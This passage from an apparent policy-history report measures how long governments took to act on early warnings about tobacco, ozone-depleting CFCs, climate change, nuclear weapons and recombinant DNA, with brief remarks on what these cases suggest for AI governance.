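Counting from 1950 makes governments look quicker to respond than counting from the earliest warnings would. Doll and Hill cited a German case-control study from 1939, in which 3 of 86 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14 of 86 healthy men. Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, also linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939. Applying the rule that the earliest qualifying warning counts would lengthen the American lags to 26 and 70 years. The tobacco count is an exception to that rule because the German work was little known in English and the 1950 studies were the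 first large ones that British and American officials could not easily overlook. This later start makes the tobacco lags somewhat short compared with the asbestos lags, which are counted from an inspector's observations.

This report uses 2009 as the date of the main measure because that year's law let a federal agency, the FDA, set standards for what cigarettes contain. Labels and advertising bans had left the cigarette unchanged, and the 1998 settlement was a contract with companies that could go on selling the same product. The FDA cannot ban cigarettes outright or reduce their nicotine to zero, but it can require nicotine levels too low to keep people addicted, which could remove most of the danger.

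The FDA did not propose a limit on nicotine in cigarettes until January 2025. Its 2011 rule requiring picture warnings failed, although more than 120 countries have them, according to *Effects of cigarette package colors and warning labels*. By the time the law passed in 2009, smoking had already fallen from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 21%, as taxes, smoke-free laws and public knowledge spread. The 59 years from the 1950 studies to the 2009 law therefore measure the wait for a legal power large enough to deal with the danger. If only a rule that has removed most of the danger counts as a response, tobacco is a censored case, with an American lag of at least 76 years by 2026.

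## The ozone layer, with climate change as a comparison

The warning about the ozone layer came from a calculation, whereas the warnings about asbestos and tobacco came from people who had seen or counted the sick. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Nobody had measured any loss at that point, but the United States banned most CFC sprays within four years, and about two dozen countries agreed within thirteen years to halve their use of the gases.

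### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs are compounds of carbon, fluorine and chlorine. Manufacturers liked them because they do not burn or poison people, and they rarely react with other substances. Most pollutants leave the lower atmosphere when they react with something or rain washes them out. CFCs hardly dissolve in water, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere cannot break them apart. In the early 1970s, the amount in the air roughly equalled the total ever made. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years, long enough to drift into the stratosphere, which holds most of the world's ozone.

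At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, the ultraviolet light is strong enough to knock a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule. Two reactions follow:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen.
2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The new molecule meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again.

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can react with another ozone molecule. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules in total, according to a Columbia University lecture slide. The cycle pauses when chlorine reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, but another reaction can release the chlorine. The cycle ends permanently only when the chlorine compounds sink back into the lower atmosphere.

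Molina and Rowland also saw that ozone loss would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, because CFCs take years to rise through the atmosphere. Even if emissions held steady, the concentration of CFCs would climb to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. The health consequences were already fairly clear. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) recounts a 1971 estimate that linked each 1% loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

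### The American aerosol ban

By June 1975 an American government task force had called the ozone problem a real concern, according to *Aerosol Sprays* (1975), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. The recognition lag was therefore about one year. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported the hypothesis but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. A month later the FDA and EPA proposed a phase-out anyway. In 1977 Congress let EPA regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and so endanger health, a much easier test than proof of damage.

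The agencies ordered the ban in March 1978. EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which it later also used for an asbestos ban that failed in court. According to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), companies had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October and stop shipping existing stock between states by April 1979. Inhalers, some insecticides and a few other products were exempt.

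The ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95%, which removed nearly half of the country's total CFC consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993). Some of that fall came before the ban. CFC releases from aerosols dropped from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, because frightened consumers had started to avoid the sprays and many manufacturers had switched to other gases or to pumps. The ban cost little and mostly finished a change already under way.

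The 1978 ban covered aerosols, the largest American use of the gases. Some popular histories say that the chemical industry blocked regulation for ten years, until the ozone hole appeared, but this is wrong for aerosols. The industry did try to block regulation. An executive of DuPont, the largest producer, told a Senate panel that the hypothesis was "purely speculative", and in 1975 the company took out a full-page advertisement promising to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard.

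The United States was slower to control CFCs in uses other than aerosols. EPA expected to decide in 1979 whether to control them in refrigerators and air conditioners, and in April 1980 it announced that it intended to freeze total production. Little happened after Ronald Reagan was elected that year. In 1982, members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew in 1982.

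European governments did less. In 1980 the European Community froze its capacity to make the two main CFCs and called for a 30% cut in their use in aerosols. Joe Farman, writing for the European Environment Agency, called the freeze little more than a token gesture, since most plants were running well below capacity. Growing use of CFCs in plastic foams soon offset the cuts in aerosols. The American ban may have made further action harder. By 1985 the United States refused to act alone again, pointing out that its share of world production had fallen from 46% to 28%.

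### Did the ozone hole produce the treaty?

Negotiations for an international agreement began in 1981 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). From 1983 the United States asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. The Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity instead. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed countries only to cooperate on research and share information. But it gave UNEP the power to start talks on binding controls, as EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* notes.

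Two months later Farman and his colleagues reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40%. The finding surprised them and other scientists, who had expected the first losses high above the tropics and only slow changes near the poles. NASA's software had flagged the very low satellite readings as suspect, and NASA scientists were still re-examining them when the British paper appeared.

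The treaty followed in 1987, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* describes quick action after a discovery. Farman similarly believed that events had overtaken the negotiators. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed, though both men had a stake in the answer. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Benedick said that most scientists at the time treated the hole as an anomaly that did not fit the models and might have natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss over the latitudes where most people live. Strong evidence that CFCs were to blame came from an Antarctic expedition that released its first results two weeks after the signing, and from a scientific review in March 1988.

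Declassified White House records support Benedick's account of the American side. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes how the State Department and EPA fought for deep cuts in 1987 against a group led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, which questioned the science and the cost. That May the Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. Officials also feared that without a treaty the courts would force EPA to restrict American companies alone. Reagan wrote in his diary on June 18 that he did not "have the answers", but by June 24 he had approved every option that the State Department and EPA both supported. The records do not establish what changed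 his mind, but the economists' case was based on predicted skin cancers and did not depend on the ozone hole.

Benedick's account still does not explain the timing. The talks had been stuck for years before May 1985. In September 1986 DuPont told its customers that it accepted the need for some controls, and in 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a prompt cut of at least half. Publicity about the hole probably influenced both, although a large scientific assessment and progress on substitutes came in the same period. Earlier work had already produced a negotiating forum, an American law that made inaction risky, and a decade of research. Without these, two years would hardly have been enough. The hole probably led to a much larger cut than the freeze or wider aerosol ban that might otherwise have been agreed.

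### Montreal and its revisions

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrial countries to halve CFCs by 1998 and to freeze halons, related bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. The cut was a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans had proposed and the freeze the Europeans preferred. Developing countries got ten extra years, during which they could increase their use up to a limit.

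David Fahey, an American government scientist who later helped lead the treaty's scientific panel, said the countries had only "agreed to build a brake pedal" (Colorado Public Radio, *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn't The Political Football*, 2017). Falkner (2005) calls the original deal a partial solution that later revisions made effective. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out several CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries switch. Further revisions followed in 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, and the list of controlled chemicals grew from 8 to more than 90. Farman calculated that no version before 1995 guaranteed that chlorine and bromine would ever return to their late-1970s levels.

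On the forecasts available at the time, the 1987 protocol counts as the main measure, which gives a response time of 13 years. EPA expected it to limit ozone loss to 1.2% by 2100, compared with 50% if nobody acted. The models turned out to be too optimistic, and judged by what later proved necessary, the main measure came in 1995, after 21 years. The 13-year figure is fairer for judging the governments of 1987, which could only act on the models they had, but it makes the response look more complete than it was.

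Every country has since ratified the protocol. A 2022 assessment found the ozone layer on course to recover within decades. Recovery is slow because old CFCs are still in the air. Farman noted that at least 37% of the CFC-12 present around 2000 would remain in 2100.

### Climate change since 1979

In 1979 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the earth by about 3 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. The foreword cautioned that waiting to see might mean waiting until it was too late. Like the ozone warning, the Charney report was based on a mechanism and models, and came before anyone had clearly detected the effect.

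Counting from 1979 rather than from earlier work makes governments' response look faster. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the warming effect in 1896, but he thought a warmer world would be pleasant, so his paper was not a warning. In 1965, President Johnson's science advisers wrote that the change could be harmful. That statement arguably counts as a warning, and starting from it would add fourteen years to the response time. The Charney report is the more useful starting point for a comparison with ozone because it gave governments a specific estimate from a panel convened for the purpose.

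In December 1988 the United Nations General Assembly declared climate change a common concern of mankind. More than 180 countries signed a framework convention in 1992, but the United States insisted that it contain no binding limits on emissions. Like the Vienna Convention, it instead required countries to report and planned further negotiations. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set the first binding international limits, requiring the industrial countries as a group to cut emissions to about 5% below their 1990 level for the period 2008 to 2012. Some countries had acted sooner on their own. Finland, for example, introduced a carbon tax in 1990.

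The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 brought in nearly every country by letting each choose its own target. Governments must submit a target, but the treaty does not oblige them to meet it. Global carbon dioxide emissions remain far above their 1979 level, so no rule or programme yet removes most of the danger.

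| Measure | Response lag | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American aerosol ban, 1978 | 4 years | 1 year | 3 years | About a year |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 years | 3 years | 10 years | 2 years to take force, 11 to the full cut |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 18 years | 9 years | 9 years | 8 years to take force |
| Main measure on climate, none by 2026 | At least 47 years | 9 years | At least 38 years | Not begun |

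International recognition of the ozone danger dates from 1977, when governments agreed on a UN research plan. For climate change, it dates from the 1988 resolution. American officials took climate change seriously almost at once, since the White House had asked for the Charney report. Most of the wait on climate has been a decision lag. The lag for the main measure is censored, meaning it has not yet ended, and its final length will matter when these lags are used in a forecast.

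### What each treaty offered the United States

Sunstein, a legal scholar, asks why the United States led the world on ozone but resisted limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did roughly the reverse. He argues that each country supported the treaty that looked cheap for what the country would gain, and that neither had changed its character. The following figures, in billions of dollars, are the estimates he thinks best represent what American officials believed.

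| Treaty | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Benefits if the US complied alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal (1985 dollars) | 3,575 | 21 | 1,373 |
| Kyoto (1990 dollars) | 12 | 325 | 0 |

The last column matters most to Sunstein's argument. By EPA's estimate, the benefits to the United States of protecting the ozone layer would have been more than sixty times its costs even if it had acted alone, so it had little reason to cheat. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that environmental treaties are often said to solve, in which each country does best by polluting while the others cut back, and all end up worse off. Kyoto looked like a loss for Americans even with full compliance. The economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose work Sunstein uses, expected the protocol to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. Emissions from China and India would keep growing, and the rich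 countries had promised little more than a return to 1990 levels.

Europe's behaviour fits the same account. Britain exported CFCs and listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers. The Kyoto Protocol required less of Europeans than it appeared to. Germany accepted a cut of 8% from its 1990 emissions, but they had already fallen by 10% because East German industry had collapsed. Russia was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990 but was emitting only 70% of that, so it had valuable permits to sell.

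The ozone figures depended on counting skin cancer deaths up to 2165 and on using a low discount rate, which preserved much of the value of lives saved in the distant future. When EPA made its case for the asbestos ban two years after Montreal, it counted lives saved over only thirteen years. Part of the difference in apparent benefits between hazards comes from how far ahead an agency chooses to look.

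Daniel Magraw, an American official from 1992 to 2001, denies that cost-benefit analysis played a strong role in policy on the Kyoto Protocol. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (Magraw, 2008), he blames a Congress hostile to regulation, the Bush administration's ties to the oil industry and its dislike of multilateral agreements. When a staff member asked President Bush why he would not sign the treaty, Bush reportedly answered that it wouldn't be cool. Magraw also points out that the Senate never voted on the treaty. Its 95–0 vote came before the Kyoto meeting, on a resolution opposing any agreement that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the economy.

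His testimony makes it less likely that officials consulted a table and followed it, but Sunstein had not claimed that they did. He described a rough, widely shared sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, and the Senate's unanimous vote is good evidence of it. Magraw's argument about Kyoto's purpose is stronger. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich countries showed that they would cut emissions first, so judging this first step by its own small effect on temperature leaves out most of its possible value.

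Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, accept that perceived national costs and benefits matter but object to the estimates. Nordhaus and Boyer modeled catastrophe as a single chance of losing 25% of world income, then converted it into a much smaller certain loss. A country that thinks of emission cuts as insurance might pay well above the amount of that certain loss. Orszag and Dinan also doubt Sunstein's proposal to draw China in with generous emission permits, because buying those permits would make the deal worse for the United States.

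National cost alone does not explain who ratified the Kyoto Protocol, either. Canada ratified it, although Canadian emissions rose 24% between 1990 and 2003, compared with 13% in the United States. Sunstein suggests that some governments never expected the limits to bind them. *The Comparative Politics of Climate Change*, which compares the American and Australian refusals with ratification by Canada, Japan, Russia and the European Union, also considers voters' demands, leaders' moral commitments and political institutions. These factors probably explain some of the differences between countries with similar costs, but they are less useful for explaining why both American parties welcomed the Montreal Protocol and rejected Kyoto.

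### Producers, substitutes and trade

The Montreal Protocol cost little partly because a few companies made most CFCs and could switch to selling other chemicals. Five companies made all the bulk CFCs in the United States in 1978, and thirteen groups of companies later accounted for about 75% of world production. Negotiators could therefore win over much of the industry by persuading a few boards of directors. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, vehicles, farms and forests in every country, and owners of coal and oil reserves cannot simply start selling a different chemical.

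CFCs were not especially profitable, and by 1986 DuPont had made progress on replacements that it might sell at a better margin. It wanted many countries to join a treaty so that competitors could not move production to countries outside it. Some Europeans suspected that American producers had secretly developed substitutes before the US government pushed for controls.

Substitutes were partly a result of regulation, however. The aerosol ban had given American companies a reason to look for alternatives, while European producers still insisted during the talks that replacements did not exist or cost too much. The prospect of a treaty then created a market for substitutes. If governments had waited until good ones were available for every use, they might have waited much longer. But acting quickly also meant accepting flawed replacements. Many of the first, the HCFCs, still damaged ozone,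 though less than CFCs did, and the HFCs, which spared it, were powerful greenhouse gases. Countries did not agree to reduce HFCs until 2016. Farman thought that negotiators had accepted the industry's preferred chemicals too readily and should have encouraged more radical changes in technology.

The protocol also allowed trade sanctions, which made it expensive to stay outside or break the rules, while the fund paid poorer countries to join. Kyoto had no comparable penalty, and copying the sanctions would have been hard. CFCs were a small part of world commerce, and a country could lose access to them without losing much else. Fossil fuels go into almost everything that countries trade, so a ban strict enough to enforce a climate treaty would also hurt the countries imposing it.

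## Nuclear weapons, from Szilard's patent to the Manhattan Project

People who warned about asbestos, cigarettes and CFCs asked governments to restrict products that companies already sold. In the 1930s the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard warned of a weapon that did not yet exist, and a government that believed him could respond by building it first. The United States began a full-scale programme to build it in 1942, eight years after Szilard described the idea in a patent. The programme shows how fast a government can fund something it wants, but bringing nuclear weapons under any international control took much longer.

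### An idea without a material

Szilard left Germany for London in 1933. Physicists knew that atomic nuclei held enormous energy but had no practical way to release it. They fired charged particles at nuclei, which repelled nearly all of them, and that year Ernest Rutherford, who had pioneered the method, called hopes of atomic power "moonshine". Szilard thought of using the neutron, a particle discovered in 1932 that can enter a nucleus easily because it has no charge. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and gave off two, each of those could trigger the same reaction in another nucleus, starting a chain reaction in which the number of reactions doubled at every step. Uranium later turned out to behave in roughly this way, and about eighty doublings would split a kilogram of it.

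Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, calls the details "kind of a confused mess". One of Szilard's examples relied on bound pairs of neutrons, which nobody had observed. Another used beryllium in a reaction that absorbs energy instead of releasing it. He had named uranium and thorium as candidates in a draft but removed the passage. Wellerstein concludes that the patent didn't describe a bomb, or really a reactor, and that a sensible person in 1934 could have dismissed Szilard as a crank.

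Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's career for lessons about AI, reads the patent more generously. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*, which scores Szilard's efforts against other attempts to prevent distant dangers, quotes her finding that his 1934 amendments covered the potential for explosives and the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. These readings are mostly compatible, because Szilard could work out what a chain reaction would do without knowing of any substance that would sustain one.

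The British War Office refused to keep the patent secret. The Admiralty agreed to do so in February 1936, after Szilard wrote that the process could lead to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", but it funded no research. Szilard had also tried to persuade British physicists to share dangerous results only among laboratories in a few friendly countries. Most of them thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. Some suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent. He complained in 1935 that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", which is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later.

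### Fission and the campaign for secrecy

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in Berlin that neutrons could split a uranium nucleus into two roughly equal pieces. Szilard heard about this process, called fission, in New York the next month and saw that it might be the reaction he had been looking for. He urged physicists outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on it. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

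By March 1939, experiments at Columbia had shown that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication, and leading British and American physicists supported the delay. In Paris, Frédéric Joliot refused. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart reconstructs his reasons from letters and interviews. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. He also feared losing the credit that would bring in money for nuclear power. In addition, an American news story had wrongly suggested that the key result was already public.

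On April 22 his group published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission in a scientific journal. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, which began official research within weeks of the article's publication. Szilard's secret patent had not led to such research in three years.

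The secrecy campaign had more success in 1940. Fermi agreed to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and could therefore be used to slow them down in a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained enough of. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. The government had told Szilard that physicists could censor themselves if they felt it necessary, so even this arrangement was voluntary and does not count as a measure.

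### From $6,000 to $1.9 billion

The American government first heard about fission weapons in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy. Officers met Fermi and asked him to keep them informed. Szilard then turned to Albert Einstein, whose name President Roosevelt would recognise. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he also thought that Einstein, unlike most scientists, was not afraid of looking foolish. In a letter dated August 2, 1939, Einstein warned that Germany might be working on a bomb. The economist Alexander Sachs took the letter to Roosevelt in October, and the president set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the head of a government laboratory.

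The committee met on October 21. Szilard proposed an experiment with about 100 tonnes of graphite in a memorandum, *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future* (Szilard, 1939). The committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. The Army and Navy supplied the first $6,000 in February 1940, and by November the scientists had spent only about $3,200 on materials. These figures come from Atomic Archive's copy of *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account.

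| Date | American money for uranium work |
|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 |
| November 1940 | $40,000 for one contract with Columbia |
| November 1941 | About $300,000 in total, for 16 projects |
| Mid-1942 | About $84 million proposed for 1943 |
| December 1942 | $500 million itemised in the plan Roosevelt approved |
| End of 1945 | $1.89 billion in total |

The large sums came after the British MAUD committee reported in July 1941. The committee calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Most physicists had imagined a bomb made of tons of ordinary uranium, which no aircraft could carry. According to the text at the Nuclear Museum, a plant for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb would be ready by the end of 1943. American reviewers had just told Vannevar Bush,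 who directed the US government's wartime science, that a bomb was unlikely before 1945 and that they could promise no immediate applications of uranium research.

Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, 1941, and got permission to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. The Army took over construction in 1942, and on December 28 Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. The project's final cost was $1,889,604,000, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Funding approved by November 1941 was less than 0.02% of that. Wellerstein (2013) points out in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that about 80% of the total went to plants that made uranium-235 and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4% to the Los Alamos laboratory that designed them. Bush had expected bomb production to start around the beginning of 1945, which was nearly right, but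 he had estimated the cost at $400 million.

### How much did Szilard change?

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a different time without the Einstein letter, which popular histories usually treat as the start of the Manhattan Project. He thinks some other part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He says that Briggs kept the British report to himself, and that Bush learned of its importance only after a British visitor came to find out what had happened to it. Gosling (1999), in *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history, says instead that Bush received a draft in July through an American office in London. Gosling also gives the early committee more credit, counting its creation as the first of many small decisions that led to the bomb.

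The spending supports Wellerstein on the main point, though the British report was not the only influence. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, had been pressing for faster work since early 1941, and his colleagues had just shown that plutonium could fission too. An American review in November, written without access to the British report, reached the same basic conclusion. The early committee also kept several physicists working on uranium who might otherwise have gone to other war work.

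Grace reaches mixed conclusions in *New report* (2015), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. She credits Szilard with several important predictions, including that a chain reaction was possible and that bombs based on one could matter in a war with Germany. She finds that his patent neither kept the idea secret nor got the military interested. His secrecy campaign probably slowed the German project, but that project was so far behind for other reasons that the delay may have made little difference. She agrees that the committee created after Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the later acceleration. The government's largest decision depended mostly on other people's work, even though Szilard had been right about the danger years before almost everyone else.

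### Why the money came quickly

Fear of Germany was the main motive for the American bomb program. Roosevelt approved uranium research in 1939 because he did not want Hitler to be the only leader with atomic bombs. But that fear alone did not bring in much money. By April 1940 the uranium committee knew that a large part of a Berlin research institute was working on uranium, and it still made no definite recommendation. Spending rose once Bush had a credible estimate that a bomb could be ready in time to affect the war, which was alarming because Germany might build one too.

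Germany did not have to be close to a bomb to spur the Allies to build one. Gosling reports that Germany was little nearer a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. It never built the industrial plants a bomb required. The Allies did not learn how little progress Germany had made until late 1944. By then the Manhattan Project had its own factories, and it continued.

Very few people had to agree to the project. Roosevelt limited discussion of policy to himself, the vice-president, the secretary of war, the Army chief of staff, Bush and Bush's deputy, James Conant. Roosevelt approved the November 1941 review by sending it back with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep it in a safe. Secrecy then kept the project out of ordinary politics. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could count on money as long as the White House supported him. He skipped the usual trial plants and built factories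 before the research behind them was finished. Nobody could sue to stop the project, the way asbestos manufacturers later sued the EPA, and no industry stood to lose its market.

The government paying for the project also stood to gain military power from it, whereas a ban on asbestos would have saved workers' lives at manufacturers' expense. The reviewers of November 1941 wrote that fission might become the predominant factor in war within a few years. The government could also afford the project, which by Brookings' figures cost about 0.6% of what the United States spent on the whole war. A peacetime budget probably could not have absorbed so large a gamble as easily, and the war may explain as much of the speed as the rivalry does.

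### Controlling the weapon

None of this money reduced the danger that other countries would build nuclear weapons and use them. During the war, Szilard, Bush and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race, and Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 for international control. In September 1945 Bush told President Truman that a secret race "can lead to a very unhappy world".

The American government took the idea seriously for a short time. In 1946 a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international body control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve the American lead and rejected it. In 1968 governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.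 By then the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other, and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. The American arsenal grew from two bombs in 1945 to a peak of more than 32,000, according to NTI. The number of nuclear weapons worldwide is now rising for the first time since the Cold War, as Glaser (2025) noted in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies for a Safer, More Peaceful World*.

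The rivalry that got the bomb funded so quickly also made arms control harder. A government can build a weapon alone, but it can't limit an arms race without its rival's consent, and the rival may reasonably suspect that the proposed limits are meant to keep it behind.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear weapons. She sorted them into four areas: the early development of a powerful technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose software built largely by private companies, while bombs need physical materials that inspectors can find. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, help people avoid repeating plans that failed, such as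 the Baruch Plan, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It can also show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Her defence works well for borrowing ideas but less well for borrowing a number of years, because the lag in one case is a guide to another only if similar causes produced both. The works she reviewed also draw conflicting lessons about secrecy. Grace thinks Szilard's campaign helped make physicists more aware of the uses of their research. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, points to the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project and argues that developers of powerful AI could not count on a secret lead to give them time for safety work.

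### The lags

The lags for research and the bomb start with the 1934 patent, and the lag for the treaty starts with Bohr's appeals in 1944.

| Measure | Response lag | Recognition | Decision | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American uranium research, 1939 | 5 years | 5 years | Less than a year | Less than a year |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years | Less than a year |
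| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 24 years | 2 years | 22 years | 2 years |

The uranium committee told Roosevelt on November 1, 1939, that an atomic bomb was possible, which we count as recognition. We count his approval of the research that same autumn as the first measure. If we instead counted the first transfer of money, in February 1940, the lag would be six years.

Even an estimate of five years overstates how slowly American officials responded. Szilard had given his warning secretly to Britain, and the physics behind it was mostly wrong until fission was discovered. The United States approved research within a year of Pegram's telephone call in March 1939, and the full programme within four years. Most of the delay before that was spent waiting for a single laboratory discovery, and nobody in 1934 could have known whether it would take five years or fifty. With asbestos, officials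 waited decades for illness to appear in people already exposed.

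## Recombinant DNA, a fast response and the question of false alarms

Szilard had little success persuading physicists to hold back dangerous research. Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join genes from different organisms, and this time the leading researchers agreed to pause. The United States had rules in force within three years of their public warning. The accidents they feared never happened, so the case also raises the question of how often early warnings are wrong.

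### The technique and the feared accident

An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA wherever a certain short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends on the pieces. Two pieces cut this way stick together even if they come from unrelated species, and another enzyme seals the join. A biologist can put a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and grow as many copies of the gene as needed. If the bacteria can also use the gene, they make the protein it encodes, such as insulin.

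In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer class that she planned to copy genes from SV40, a monkey virus, in the bacterium *E. coli*. Her teacher, Robert Pollack, was alarmed because SV40 could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Bacteria that escaped the laboratory might spread a cancer gene through the population. Pollack called Berg, who at first dismissed the danger but gave up the experiment a few months later, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

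### From a private call to federal rules

That summer in Sicily, about eighty people argued over the hazards until midnight, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. In January 1973 Berg helped to organise a meeting on tumour viruses at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that one speaker thought controlling cancer might be well worth even five or ten deaths. Berg then had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All of them had antibodies, so they had all been exposed to the virus, though nobody had become ill.

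The public warning followed a June 1973 Gordon Conference, one of a series of small scientific meetings. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) announced there that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids and grown the result in bacteria. The participants voted to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who chaired the meeting, wrote in it that some hybrid molecules "may prove hazardous to laboratory workers and to the public".

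The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. By then other laboratories were requesting plasmids, some for the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had abandoned, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria resistance to drugs that could still kill them, and experiments that would link animal virus genes to plasmids.

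About 150 scientists met at Asilomar from February 24 to 27, 1975, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work should resume with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier work, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The conference deferred some experiments, including any with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

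A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, spent a year and a half turning these proposals into detailed guidelines (Singer 1976). The NIH released them on June 23, 1976, and they took effect the same day for its own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH 1976).

The response lag is therefore three years, from the 1973 letter to the 1976 guidelines. It is not measured from Pollack's 1971 telephone call because the call was private, but even that would give only five years. NIH set up its committee in 1974, in response to the call for a pause, so the recognition lag was one year and the decision lag two. There was no implementation lag. The guidelines count as both the first measure and the main one, because NIH paid for much of the American research and the rules dealt with most of the danger as scientists then understood it.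 However, the guidelines bound only NIH-supported work, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) noted, and companies could ignore them.

### Why it took three years

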